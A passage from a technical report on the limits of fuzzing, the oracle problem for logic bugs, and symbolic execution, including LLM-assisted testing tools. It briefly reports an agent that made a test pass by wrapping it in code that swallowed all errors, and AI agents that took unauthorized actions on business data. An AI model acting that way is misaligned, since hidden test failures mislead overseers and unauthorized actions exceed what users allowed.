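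Google's 2021 settings for OSS-Fuzz already stopped a run at any signed overflow, so the fuzzer would have reported this bug as soon as `len` overflowed. But `len` would overflow only if the harness turned on `XML_PARSE_HUGE`, an option that lifts the parser's usual size limits, and the fuzzer supplied more than 2 GB of input.

AFL++ does not generate inputs over 1 MB by default. According to a comment in its settings file, the limit should stay under 100 MB, which is still less than a twentieth of the size needed. libFuzzer's default memory limit is 2,048 MB, so the input alone would use it up before the parser stored anything. Some harnesses set far lower limits. For example, an OSS-Fuzz run for the chat program irssi, shown by the security company Trail of Bits, allows 2,048 bytes per input.

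Fuzzers limit input size because one that ran 2 GB inputs 500 times a second would have to produce about a terabyte of data every second. Raising the limit alone wouldn't be enough to find integer errors that need very long inputs, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, and a name that is merely longer adds no edge coverage.

Wellnhofer (2022), in *[CVE-2022-40303] Fix integer overflows with XML_PARSE_HUGE*, left the counters as they were and limited the size of the input they count. Even with XML_PARSE_HUGE on, names can now have at most 10 million bytes and other content at most a billion, so a 32-bit integer is large enough.

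### A counter that takes twelve hours to fill

Poppler, the library that Ubuntu's standard document viewer uses to display PDF files, kept its reference counts in 32-bit integers. A reference count is the number of places in a program still using a shared object, and the program deletes the object when the count falls to zero. If a count went up 2^32 times, it would wrap back to zero, and Poppler would delete an object that was still in use.

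Kevin Backhouse, who found the bug, built a PDF file that triggers it. According to the GitHub Security Lab advisory, the file has a list of 2^24 annotations (comments, links and other objects on a page) shared by 2^8 pages, which produces 2^24 × 2^8 = 2^32 references. Because the list is compressed, the file is only 3.1 KB, well within any fuzzer's size limit. But triggering the bug took 12 hours, at roughly 100,000 references a second.

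The sanitizers would give no early warning here either. The count passes the signed limit of 2,147,483,647 halfway through, but Poppler stores it in an atomic integer, a type that threads can share safely, and C++ allows that type to wrap around. AddressSanitizer would catch the use of the deleted object, but only after the 12 hours.

| | Input size | Time per run | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++, default limits | 1 MB | 1 second | No limit |
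| libFuzzer, default limits | 4,096 bytes without seeds | 20 minutes | 2,048 MB |
| OSS-Fuzz limits | Varies by harness | About 25 seconds | 2.5 GB |
| Needed for the libxml2 bug | Over 2 GB | Not reported | Over 2 GB |
| Needed for the Poppler bug | 3.1 KB | 12 hours | Not reported |

Google's *FAQ* for OSS-Fuzz gives the service's time and memory limits and says that projects could not change them. Poppler's 12 hours are more than 1,700 times the time limit. In practice most runs end much sooner, and GitHub puts the usual limit at 1 to 10 milliseconds. If a tester let every run continue for a day, one processor would test a single input a day instead of millions.

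If OSS-Fuzz had found a file like Backhouse's, it would have reported a timeout. The service reports only one timeout per harness until someone fixes it, and GitHub warns that many timeouts are false alarms, though it still recommends looking at them. Poppler's developers fixed the overflow by limiting the number of annotations. A developer with only a timeout report might have added the same limit to make the file load faster, and removed the overflow without knowing it was there.

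## Why do logic errors go unnoticed even when a test triggers them?

Poppler's overflow would at least have produced a timeout, but a logic error usually produces no sign that anything is wrong. The program breaks one of its own rules and then finishes normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), a study of how well language models find such errors, defines them as conflicts with software's invariants, the implicit rules that govern how it should work.

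### Three bugs and three normal runs

Suppose the company with the packing line also wrote these three functions, which are again invented:

```c
int crates_needed(int items, int per_crate) {
  return items / per_crate;
}

int cancel_order(struct user *u, struct order *o) {
  o->status = CANCELLED;
  return OK;
}

int on_message(struct session *s, struct message *m) {
  if (m->type == KEY)    s->trusted = check_key(m);
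  if (m->type == WEIGHT) save_weight(m);
  return OK;
}
```

For 30 items at 12 to a crate, `crates_needed` returns 2, which leaves six items without a crate. The error occurs because C drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers. The division is legal, so no sanitizer reports it, and 2 is a plausible number of crates, so the result doesn't look wrong.

The function `cancel_order` should check that the customer cancelling an order is the one who placed it, but it doesn't. If customer 7 cancels customer 12's order, the status changes and the function returns OK, just as it would for customer 12. Coverage doesn't reveal the bug, because the function has no branches and a single test covers all of it. A coverage tool can't report the missing check as an untested branch because the check isn't in the code.

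`on_message` lets a scale send weights without first proving its identity with a secret key, as the protocol requires. The server checks the key and records the result in `trusted`, but never reads `trusted` before saving a weight. A fuzzer that mutates sequences of messages will soon try one without the key, and the server will save the weight and return OK. That run covers fewer edges than the full sequence, so the fuzzer discards it.

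### The oracle problem

Tests can easily reach and trigger each of these faults, and the wrong result is visible, but the tests lack an oracle that can distinguish it from a correct one.

Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 work by William Howden. They compare real oracles with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict. A real oracle is sound if every run it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct run.

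A fuzzer's crash detector is what Barr and colleagues call an implicit oracle, because it relies only on general knowledge about programs. By their definitions it is nearly complete, since correct programs seldom crash, so fuzzers raise few false alarms. But it is far from sound, because it also accepts wrong runs that don't crash, such as the run that puts 30 items into two crates.

An oracle can reject that run only if it includes the fact that leftover items need a crate of their own. The natural place for such facts is a formal specification, a precise description of what the program should do. Of 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012, Barr and colleagues counted 317 about oracles built from specifications and only 76 about implicit ones. But they also observe that practitioners often write no specification, so many projects can't use the kind of oracle that researchers have studied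 most.

Libraries for building neural networks have the same problem. The correct result depends on the function, the data and the surrounding calls, so *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes it as infeasible to define universal oracles that catch every silent bug.

The lack of an oracle also affects which bugs people look for. When Anthropic used its model Claude to search for unknown vulnerabilities, the researchers focused on memory corruption because crashes and sanitizers could confirm it. Logic errors leave the program running, so each report would have been harder to check. Lists of bugs found by automated searches are therefore weak evidence of how common logic errors are.

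### How many bugs are logic errors?

Databases of reported bugs are a better guide, since many reports come from people who noticed something wrong. *Have Things Changed Now?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2006) sorted 362 randomly chosen bugs in Mozilla's browser suite and the Apache web server by cause. Between 81.1% and 86.7% were "semantic" bugs, which conflict with the design requirements or the programmers' intentions. These bugs took almost twice as long to diagnose and fix as memory bugs.

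Tan, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Bug Characteristics in Open Source Software*, followed this up with 583 bugs and added the Linux kernel:

| | Mozilla | Apache | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the sample | 339 | 97 | 147 |
| Semantic | 87.0% | 82.5% | 70.1% |
| Memory | 11.8% | 12.4% | 16.3% |
| Concurrency (threads interfering) | 1.2% | 5.2% | 13.6% |

These figures overstate the share of logic errors as this report defines them, because both studies classed every bug that wasn't about memory or concurrency as semantic. In Mozilla, 9.5% of semantic bugs were missing features and 9.2% were typos. Semantic bugs also caused between 18.2% and 59.3% of the crashes, depending on the project.

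The studies also recorded each bug's effects, which matter more for a fuzzer. Tan and colleagues found that only 11.3% to 27.2% of the bugs caused a crash. A sanitizer would have exposed some of the others, but memory bugs made up at most 16.3% of any sample. Even if none of the crashes came from memory bugs, the two groups together would make up less than 44% of the bugs. Hangs would add a little. A fuzzer that watches only for these failures would have missed most of the bugs, even if it had triggered every one.

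The samples contain only bugs that somebody reported and fixed, the latest of them in 2010. Mozilla's developers were already using memory checkers, so many memory bugs presumably never entered the database, and programmers may well write them more often than the table suggests. Tan and colleagues did find that the share of semantic bugs grew as Mozilla and Linux matured.

Newer counts are harder to compare. *From Logic to Toolchains* (2026), a study of TypeScript projects, defines "logic errors" much more narrowly, covering bugs such as wrong conditions and faulty data transformations, and counts user-interface bugs separately. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that 83% of the studies it covers describe functional bugs, but that is a share of studies, not of bugs. The engines that run large language models are a clear counter-example. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference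 Engines* (2025) found that crashes were the most common symptom for every type of cause, so crash detection should work better there than it would have in Mozilla.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain such as Ethereum and moves digital money according to its code. A wrong result often causes somebody to lose money, so logic errors in smart contracts are security holes.

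*Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 516 smart contract bugs from 2021 and 2022. Code4rena, a platform where independent auditors compete to find bugs in contracts before release, supplied 462, and the other 54 came from reports on contracts already in use. Excluding bugs that an ordinary user could not exploit left 341 from the contests and 44 from the other reports.

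Zhang and colleagues then surveyed 37 detection methods, including fuzzers, symbolic execution and formal verification, which tries to prove that code obeys stated rules. Together the methods covered 17 types of bug. The researchers called a bug "machine unauditable" if it was outside the scope of all 37 methods, even if each method worked perfectly within its scope. They classed 271 of the 341 contest bugs and 35 of the 44 others as machine unauditable, or 79.5% in both cases.

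The definition overestimates what the tools can find, because real tools miss many bugs that they are designed to find. The choice of bugs may have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have run such tools before the contests and fixed the reported bugs, so the 79.5% applies to the bugs that were left. As a check, the researchers ran two leading tools, Slither and Oyente, on the collection, and neither detected any of the bugs classed as unauditable.

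One of those bugs was in a contract called Redacted Cartel, which let owners of tokens (units of digital money) give other people an allowance to spend them. Suppose Alice allows Bob to spend 10 of her tokens and Carol to spend 100, and Bob sends Carol 4 of them. Bob's allowance should fall to 6. But the contract looked up the allowance of the person receiving the tokens, subtracted 4 from that and stored the result as Bob's, so Bob could now spend 96. Every stored allowance is a valid number and the subtraction is correct, so the error is visible only to somebody who knows what an allowance is for. The bug went unnoticed through several rounds of auditing, including automatic tools, and the hacker who reported it received $560,000.

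Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the tools' oracles. Of the 37 methods, 35 relied on simple general oracles or on rules written by hand for each project. About 40% of the unauditable bugs were errors in a contract's own financial formulas or mistakes specific to one contract, and they saw no general oracle for these. They thought automatic oracles might be possible for the rest, such as cases where two assets share an ID that should be unique.

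The unauditable bugs were not noticeably harder for people to find than the auditable ones. Of the unauditable bugs, 54% were reported by only one auditor, compared with 52% of the auditable ones. This comparison could mislead, because tools may have caught the easier auditable bugs before the contests, leaving the difficult ones.

### Adding the rule

Somebody who knows the rules can turn the company's three silent bugs into crashes with one assertion each:

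- after `crates_needed`, that the number of crates times `per_crate` is at least the number of items;
- in `cancel_order`, that the user placed the order;
- before `save_weight`, that `s->trusted` is true.

With these in place, an ordinary fuzzer would probably find all three bugs within seconds while running the same code on the same kinds of input as before.

A programmer who forgot the permission check is unlikely to remember to write an assertion for it. Even if people state some rules, they may leave out the one that would expose the bug. According to Zhang and colleagues, the lending service Compound Finance lost over $80 million through a faulty interest calculation that formal verification and nine rounds of auditing had missed.

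Testers have therefore looked for partial oracles, which can reject some wrong answers even when the right one is unknown. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) names differential and metamorphic testing as the most influential.

### Comparing two programs

Differential testing gives the same input to two programs that should produce the same output and treats any difference as a possible bug. If another programmer had written `crates_needed` separately and rounded up, the two versions would differ on 30 items. A difference doesn't show which version is wrong, but with three or more versions, a majority vote gives a good hint.

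C compilers suit this method well because there are several independent ones, and a program should behave the same way whichever one compiles it. Csmith, described by Yang, Chen and colleagues in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), writes random C programs. The tester compiles each program with several compilers and compares what the compiled versions output. Csmith has to avoid undefined behaviour such as signed overflow, where compilers may legitimately disagree. Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code, which a crash detector would not have reported.

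Most programs have no independently developed version to compare against. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies, Mughal and Bilal (2026) describe a recent substitute in which a language model writes several versions of a program and the majority answer counts as correct. They consider this weaker than comparing independently developed programs. If the model tends to forget to round up, several of its versions may agree on the wrong answer of two crates.

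Testers can also compare a program's output with that of an earlier version, which is called regression testing. This catches bugs that a change introduces, but it treats existing behaviour as correct, so it would miss the bug in `crates_needed`.

### Comparing two runs of one program

Metamorphic testing checks a relation that should hold between the results of several runs. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes *e* to the power *x*. A tester can check that the results for 0.3 and −0.3 multiply to 1, allowing for rounding, without knowing the correct value of either.

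On the packing line, packing two orders together should never take more crates than packing them separately. `crates_needed` returns 2 for each of two 30-item orders, or 4 in total, but 5 for the combined order of 60. At least one of these results must be wrong, so the tester has found the bug without working out that the correct answers are 3 and 5.

SQLancer applies such relations to database engines. *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (Rigger and Su, 2020) splits a query by a condition that can be true, false or unknown. For example, a query for all orders can be split into three queries, one for orders over 20 kilograms, one for orders that are not over 20 kilograms, and one for orders with no recorded weight. The three lists together must match the full list. If an order is missing, a query has wrongly left it out, even though all four queries ran normally. The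 method found 175 bugs in widely used databases, of which 77 were logic bugs and the rest were crashes and unexpected errors.

Someone still has to think of the relation, and Barr and colleagues call automating that step the biggest challenge in metamorphic testing. Each relation also applies only to a particular kind of program. The one about lost rows works for almost any database but doesn't help determine whether a customer may cancel an order.

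### Stating a property

In property-based testing, a developer writes down something that should be true for every valid input, and a tool generates inputs to try to find a counterexample. For a sorting function, the developer requires each number in the output to be no larger than the next, instead of checking that 1, 3, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. QuickCheck, a Haskell tool, made the method popular, and Hypothesis is a version for Python.

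A faulty function can pass a loosely worded property. A sorting function that always returned an empty list would satisfy the property that the output is in order, so a careful tester would also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. For `crates_needed`, it is enough to check that the returned number of crates can hold all the items and that one fewer cannot.

Property-based testing is less popular than testing with examples because good properties are hard to think of and often require knowledge of the field. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used an agent based on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1 to read the source code and documentation of a Python module, propose properties, write tests for them in Hypothesis and run the tests. Its instructions allowed only properties that the code or its documentation strongly supported.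 When a test failed, the agent decided whether the code or the test was wrong, and it wrote a bug report only if it concluded that the code was wrong.

The researchers ran the agent on 100 Python packages, 30 of which they picked by hand and 70 of which they drew at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. It produced 984 reports in 137 hours of running time, at a cost of about $5,500. Two of the researchers then judged 50 reports:

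| | Reports judged | Valid | Valid and worth reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 50 | 56% | 32% |
| Top score in a later ranking | 21 | 86% | 81% |

The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 56% runs from 42% to 70%. The researchers drew it from the 80% of reports that the same model scored highest, so the share of valid reports among all 984 is probably lower. They estimate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug. If every report in the bottom fifth was a false alarm, the cost would be about $12.40, which is still very little.

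The agent found bugs that a crash detector would have missed. NumPy, a library for numerical computing, has a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers. The agent checked whether the function's results were all positive and found negative ones. In a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service, a function that should split a collection into chunks kept returning the first chunk. The agent found this by checking whether the chunks together made up the original collection. The developers of both packages accepted fixes.

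The companion article, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, describes a test that passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught and ignored every error. When the agent reviewed its work, it noticed this and removed the wrapper. The test then failed and exposed a real bug.

### What running the code cannot settle

The two judges often disagreed before they discussed the reports, with a kappa of 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both had the report and the code and could run the test, but it remained uncertain whether the behaviour was a bug.

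The researchers reported five bugs to the packages' developers, one of them in dateutil, a library for handling dates. When set to the old Julian calendar, its Easter function returned dates that weren't Sundays for some years. The developers replied that this was intended, because the two calendars differ, though they agreed that it was confusing. In another case, the agent flagged a class called `LookupDict` for not behaving like a Python dictionary, despite its name. A maintainer had already explained in 2022 that it wasn't supposed to. Both times, the agent ran the code correctly and observed what it did, but was wrong about what the developers wanted.

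Tools that infer rules from a program's runs have a similar weakness. Daikon, for example, collects conditions that were never violated in a set of runs. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reviewed conditions Daikon had inferred from Java programs and misjudged half of the incorrect ones.

A language model judging a program's output can use names, comments and general knowledge as well as the program's past behaviour. *LogicHunter* (2026), a tool that uses an AI agent as its oracle, found 40 previously unknown bugs in three frameworks for building AI agents, and 32 of them were silent failures. Existing test generators, using their own oracles, found none in the same frameworks, since they are designed to increase coverage for regression testing. But just over half of the studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed reached their verdicts without any specification. If a developer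 disputes such a verdict, there may be no document to settle it.

Logic errors go unnoticed mainly because nobody has stated what the program should do, and running it more times doesn't fix that. *AgenTest* (2026) offers some direct evidence from AI agents that handle business data. With one model, 8 of the 9 unauthorized actions broke a rule that was not written down, and with another model it was 9 of 10. Skipped prerequisites always broke a stated rule. Writing down the missing rules would let a test check for the unauthorized actions, while a test could already check for skipped prerequisites.

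## How much of the gap does symbolic execution close?

Writing down a missing rule helps only if some test then violates it, and a fuzzer may never guess an input that does. Symbolic execution calculates such inputs. It would find some of the bugs described so far in a fraction of a second, and would probably never find others.

### Solving for a number

Suppose the engineers who service the packing line's scale send it special messages, which begin with a fixed number. This invented function works out how long each test weighing may take if all the tests must fit into an hour:

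```c
1  int seconds_per_test(const uint8_t *msg, size_t len) {
2    if (len < 8) return -1;
3    uint32_t key = read32(msg);        // marks a service message
4    uint32_t tests = read32(msg + 4);  // how many tests to run
5    if (key != 3141592653) return -1;
6    if (tests > 500) return -1;
7    return 3600 / tests;
8  }
```

Line 7 divides by zero if a message sets the number of tests to zero. The program reaches that line only if the message starts with the first ten digits of pi. That number is a magic value, a specific value that an input must contain before the program will process it. A fuzzer that picked keys at random would need about 4.3 billion tries on average, as many as it would need to hit the weight of the empty tray.

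A symbolic execution engine starts with eight unknown bytes and calls the first four *k* and the last four *t*. It splits the run at each `if`, as it did in the parser, and treats the division as a branch too, because the divisor may or may not be zero. The conditions collected along one path are its path condition. A constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas, turns each path condition into a message:

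| What the function does | Path condition | Solver's message |
|---|---|---|
| Returns at line 5 | *k* ≠ 3,141,592,653 | *k* = 0, *t* = 0 |
| Returns at line 6 | *k* = 3,141,592,653 and *t* > 500 | *k* = 3,141,592,653, *t* = 501 |
| Divides by zero | *k* = 3,141,592,653 and *t* = 0 | *k* = 3,141,592,653, *t* = 0 |
| Returns a time | *k* = 3,141,592,653 and 1 ≤ *t* ≤ 500 | *k* = 3,141,592,653, *t* = 1 |

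The solver finds the magic value at once because the path condition states it outright.

Many tools use a variant called concolic testing, from "concrete" and "symbolic". As *ConcoLixir* (Chen, Hong and Yu, 2026) describes it, the tool runs the program on an ordinary input, records the condition at each branch, reverses one condition, solves for an input that takes the other branch, and repeats with that input. Starting from eight zero bytes, it would record *k* ≠ 3,141,592,653, reverse that condition, solve for the key and use it in its second run.

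A fuzzer with comparison tracing could also get past line 5 by copying the number into the message. The solver has a clearer advantage when the program calculates before it compares. If line 5 compared `key * 7 + 13` with the number, copying would fail, but a solver could easily find the only 32-bit key that satisfies the equation.

Some of the real bugs have this form. The web server's divisor is zero when the padding equals 4,312, a condition that a solver could satisfy easily. A solver could also quickly produce a SACK that passes both of OpenBSD's comparisons, if someone started the engine from a connection with one hole in its list.

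### What the early tools achieved

*KLEE* (Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, 2008) ran a symbolic execution engine of the same name on GNU Coreutils, 89 small programs such as `ls` and `sort` that come with most Linux systems. In about 89 hours, the engine produced tests that covered 84.5% of the lines, 16.8 percentage points more than the developers' own tests, written over 15 years. It found ten fatal errors, three more than 15 years old. Across 452 programs, including an operating system kernel, it found 56 serious bugs.

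Chen and colleagues credit KLEE and Microsoft's SAGE, among others, with scaling the method to large C programs. Driller and QSYM are hybrid fuzzers, which combine a concolic engine with a fuzzer such as AFL++. The fuzzer explores the program with little compute, and the engine solves for inputs that get past the branches where the fuzzer is stuck. The fuzzer then mutates those inputs further. SymCC made the concolic engine much faster by compiling the tracking of unknowns into the program, whereas KLEE interprets the program one instruction at a time.

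Hybrid fuzzing suits a program like `seconds_per_test`, where ordinary code is reachable only through a single rare value. It adds little when the fuzzer gets no signal of progress and the solver has no equation to solve.

### Where the method stops

In theory, exploring every path would find every unsafe input, but Baldoni and colleagues think this is unlikely to work beyond small applications.

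Path explosion is the main reason symbolic execution doesn't close the whole gap. Suppose a message has one byte for each of 64 crates on a pallet, and a function counts the damaged ones with `if (msg[i]) damaged++`. Two messages, one with every crate damaged and one with none, cover every edge. But each crate doubles the number of paths, so there are 2^64, or about 18 quintillion. An engine that finished a million paths a second would need more than 580,000 years to explore them all.

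The number of paths grows quickly in real programs. With a memory limit of 1 GB, KLEE had up to 95,982 unfinished paths at once for `hostid`, a program that only prints the computer's ID number. The peak averaged 51,385 across the Coreutils programs.

An engine can merge paths, in this case into a single path on which `damaged` is a formula with 64 terms. Merging leaves fewer paths but produces formulas that are harder to solve. *Neuro-Symbolic Execution* (2018) describes a technique that estimates this difficulty before merging.

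Long loops make the path explosion worse because the engine has to unroll them, treating each pass as separate code. FFmpeg's slice bug needs 65,536 passes. The solver can't set the slice counter to 65,535 directly, because the counter isn't part of the video. The decoder adds 1 to it for each slice, so on any path that has processed 100 slices the counter is 100, and the solver has no unknown value to solve for.

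The engine has to go round the loop 65,536 times. If each pass contained a single two-way branch that depended on the input, there would be 2^65,536 paths, a number with 19,729 digits. The engine needs only one of them, and a search that always chose "another slice" might find it. But KLEE's search favours paths likely to cover new code, and the 5,000th slice covers no code that the 50th didn't. Even at one byte per slice, the video would also need 65,536 unknown bytes, whereas Cadar and colleagues gave one of their example programs files of 2,000. Poppler's reference count has the same problem, with 65,536 times as many steps.

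A tester can shorten the search by starting the engine in the middle of the decoder and declaring the counter itself unknown. The solver should then return 65,535 almost immediately, but the tester still has to show that a real video can bring the counter that high. FFmpeg now rejects such slice numbers, but an engine started just after the new check would still report the bug.

Checksums and compression block the solver for a different reason. Solvers handle whole numbers, fixed-width arithmetic and basic text operations. According to Chen and colleagues, hash computations, regular expressions and JSON parsing often fall outside what they can model. Compression is also hard to model because the meaning of each bit can depend on all the bits before it. In Poppler's 3.1 KB file, the list of annotations is compressed, so to get a different list, an engine would have to work backwards through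 the decompressor. Engines often replace the unknown with one concrete value at such points. Later branches are then no longer tied to the input, so the solver can't find inputs that change which way they go.

Memory is another obstacle. Suppose the input determines which of 1,000 orders a program looks up, and each order is a separate object in memory. KLEE makes 1,000 copies of the path, one for each object the address could refer to, and a second independent lookup raises the total to a million. Treating memory as one long array would avoid the copies, but Cadar and colleagues expected their solver to fail on almost all the resulting formulas. They had to edit only one Coreutils program, `sort`, in which they shrank a large buffer that caused trouble for the solver.

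Programs also call the operating system, which can't open a file whose name is an unknown, so the engine needs a model of each call. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) points out that the engine must keep that model consistent on every path. If the program deletes a file on one path, the file must still exist on the paths that don't delete it.

Databases cause the same trouble. In *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026) tried CrossHair, a symbolic execution tool for Python, on 5,406 functions from 11 web applications. Without a model of the database or the web framework, it could execute 243 of them, or 4.5%.

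### Getting past a checksum

A checksum is a number calculated from a message and sent along with it, so that the receiver can detect damage. The scale's messages might end with one, which the server checks before doing anything else:

```c
if (crc32(msg, len - 4) != read32(msg + len - 4)) return -1;
```

If a fuzzer changes the weight, the checksum no longer matches, and the server rejects the message on this line. A random four-byte checksum is right about once in 4.3 billion tries. Comparison tracing can find the correct checksum unless the sender scrambles it, for example by compressing the whole message. Many developers switch the check off in the version they fuzz.

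The condition given to the solver ties the checksum to every byte of the message. For each byte, a common version of `crc32` looks up a number in a 256-entry table, at a position that depends on that byte and all the earlier ones. A 100-byte message therefore produces 100 nested lookups at unknown positions. The engine can avoid these lookups by fixing the body of the message to specific values, but then it can't vary the weight, which was the reason for using the solver.

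A reader sees a call to `crc32` and writes a few lines of Python that use the same calculation:

```python
import zlib
body = b"F" + (350000).to_bytes(4, "big")   # an empty tray
message = body + zlib.crc32(body).to_bytes(4, "big")
```

The message passes the check and triggers the empty-tray bug. Running the checksum forwards takes microseconds, and only running it backwards is hard. A code reader can construct the message because anybody can calculate a CRC. If the scale signed its messages with a secret key, a reader without the key could not construct a valid message either.

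*Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (Bouras and Mechtaev, 2026) describes Gordian, a tool that uses a language model to find a fragment the solver can't handle and write code that works back from the fragment's output to its possible inputs. In one example, the program squares *x*, adds 6 and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The tool has to find an *x* above 20 that gives 42. The model's code tries all 97 remainders and returns 6 and 91, of which only 91 is above 20.

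Bouras and Mechtaev tested Gordian on 53 "logic bombs", tiny programs that each hide a branch behind one obstacle to symbolic execution. KLEE reached 17 to 21 of the hidden branches, depending on the solver, and Gordian reached 45 to 50, depending on the language model. Of 100 attempts to write an inverse, only 45 led to an input that reached its target, and 22 produced code that ran but wasn't a valid inverse. Such mistakes waste time but don't cause false reports, because Gordian replays each input on the original program. On four real programs that process structured text, such as the XML parser libexpat, Gordian covered 48% to 56% of the lines and KLEE covered at most 26%, but the experiment didn't measure how many bugs either tool found.

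Chen and colleagues use a model more simply. When the solver fails or coverage stalls, their tool gets a few concrete inputs from the model and runs them. On three groups of Python functions, this raised average line coverage by 8.6, 15.1 and 17.0 percentage points. The whole evaluation, run with a small model from 2024, cost $1.63.

### Letting a model do the setting up

Most of the work in symbolic execution is preparation. Someone has to choose a function, decide which values are unknown and write stand-ins for everything around the function. In *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues gave this job to GPT-5. Static analysis, which scans source code for suspicious patterns without running it, flagged 87,385 places to check in ten C and C++ projects. For each place that remained after filtering, the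 model wrote a harness for the symbolic execution tool KLEE and revised the harness if it failed.

The SAILOR system found 379 previously unknown memory bugs in 6.8 million lines of code. KLEE with 86 human-written harnesses confirmed none, and 53 of those harnesses didn't compile. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 searched the same code without symbolic execution and confirmed 12.

Some of those 379 bugs may depend on states that no real input can create, because SAILOR starts in the middle of the program. It confirms each bug by running the real code under AddressSanitizer, but it calls the internal function directly with the solver's values. In the main example, the test sets a size field to 17 instead of loading a file that would produce that size. SAILOR's harnesses also replace any loop around the suspicious line with a single pass, so they can't find a bug that takes 65,536 passes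 to appear. SAILOR confirmed nothing in curl, OpenSSL or SQLite, where a function needs a long series of preparatory calls before it will run. None of its OpenSSL harnesses compiled.

Granberry and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 write the missing model of the database. CrossHair could then execute 81% of the 5,406 functions, up from 4.5%, but it explored only 3.6% exhaustively. It reported violations in 2,113 functions, of which 241 were real bugs. Most of the others came from flaws in the database model or in CrossHair itself.

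After tests on the unmodified applications, 221 of the bugs CrossHair found remained. Just by reading the code, the same language model found 1,824 bugs that the researchers could reproduce. One of the researchers rated 50 bugs from each approach without knowing which approach had found them, and about 70% of each sample seemed real.

Code reading missed 73 of the 221 bugs that CrossHair found. Most of the 221 came from odd inputs that a reader would be unlikely to think of. In the chat program Zulip, the function that checks a new password's strength crashed if the password was longer than 100 characters. In Superset, a tool for data charts, the character ² passed a test for digits and then crashed the conversion to a number.

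### Solving for an input doesn't supply the rule

The function `crates_needed` divides the items by the number per crate and drops the remainder. Its only branch is the implicit one at the division, so a symbolic execution engine can explore it completely in an instant. The engine will report that `per_crate` might be zero, but like a fuzzer, it has no oracle to identify the six items left without a crate as a bug.

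If somebody adds an assertion that the crates must hold all the items, the solver will immediately find a counterexample, perhaps one item and crates that hold two. But somebody has to supply that rule. Cadar and colleagues used differential testing, where the rule is that two versions of a program should behave the same way. They ran KLEE on 67 Coreutils programs together with their counterparts in Busybox, a suite for small devices, and found errors that never caused a crash.

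Granberry's agent wrote the rules itself, as conditions on what each function should accept and return. One rule exposed a typo in a customer database. When a user marked a currency as the national one, the program should have set its exchange rate to 1, but it wrote the 1 into a yes-or-no field. Most of the other bugs CrossHair found were crashes. The agent noticed 829 further bugs while reading the code to write the rules, before CrossHair ran.

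Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 use a symbolic execution engine with only the source code, and the model rediscovered none of 21 known logic bugs, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*.

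## What do studies of fuzzing show about the bugs it misses?

Researchers can test fuzzers on known bugs and count the ones the fuzzers miss. In *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025) tested 13 fuzzers and five static analysers on Magma, a benchmark of 112 bugs in seven open-source programs, including SQLite, the encryption library OpenSSL and the programming language PHP. Each is a real bug that somebody reported and the makers of Magma later put back into a newer version of the program.

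### 112 known bugs

Magma adds a check to each bug that records when the faulty code runs in a state that makes it misbehave. A fuzzer gets credit for triggering a bug even if nothing crashes, so the benchmark tests only two of the four conditions, reaching the bug and triggering it. Each fuzzer ran on each program ten times for 48 hours each, and the table counts every bug that at least one run triggered.

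| | Bugs found, out of 112 |
|---|---|
| All 13 fuzzers together | 43 |
| AFL++ | 37 |
| All five static analysers, matched automatically | 40 |
| CodeQL, matched automatically | 31 |
| All five static analysers, checked by hand | 12 |
| CodeQL, checked by hand | 8 |

CodeQL is an analyser from GitHub that searches source code with queries for known kinds of mistake. It did almost as well as AFL++ under automatic matching, which counted a bug as found if a tool had reported something similar in the same function. For example, a report of poor input checking counted as finding an unchecked array index. Two researchers then read all 424 reports in the affected functions and judged that only 35 described the bug closely enough for a code reviewer to identify it.

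With the corrected figures, the 18 tools together found at most 55 of the 112 bugs. The static analysers produced about 44,000 reports. Some of those may describe real bugs that nobody knew about, but each researcher needed about 20 hours to judge 424 of them. At that pace, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, to judge them all.

Running several fuzzers adds little. AFL++ alone found 37 of the 43 bugs that 13 fuzzers found between them, and all 13 found the same quarter of the 43. Two more sophisticated fuzzers, Angora and a version of AFL that uses the concolic engine SymCC, often did worse than simpler ones.

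The fuzzers missed 69 bugs, for different reasons in different programs. In libxml2, OpenSSL and PHP, they never ran the faulty code for many of the missed bugs. In Poppler, SQLite and the image library libpng, they ran the faulty code for many bugs but never in a state that made it misbehave. Fuzzers also did worse on calculation errors than on most other kinds of bug, and Hassler and colleagues suggest these errors may need specific input values. Value coverage might have helped with some of them.

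No fuzzer in the test could have found at least one of the PHP bugs, because it occurs only on 32-bit computers and all the test machines were 64-bit. The bug is an overflow of a 32-bit number, which a 64-bit computer widens before it can overflow. A fuzzer tests one compiled version of a program on one kind of machine, so it may miss bugs that are in the source code but not in that version.

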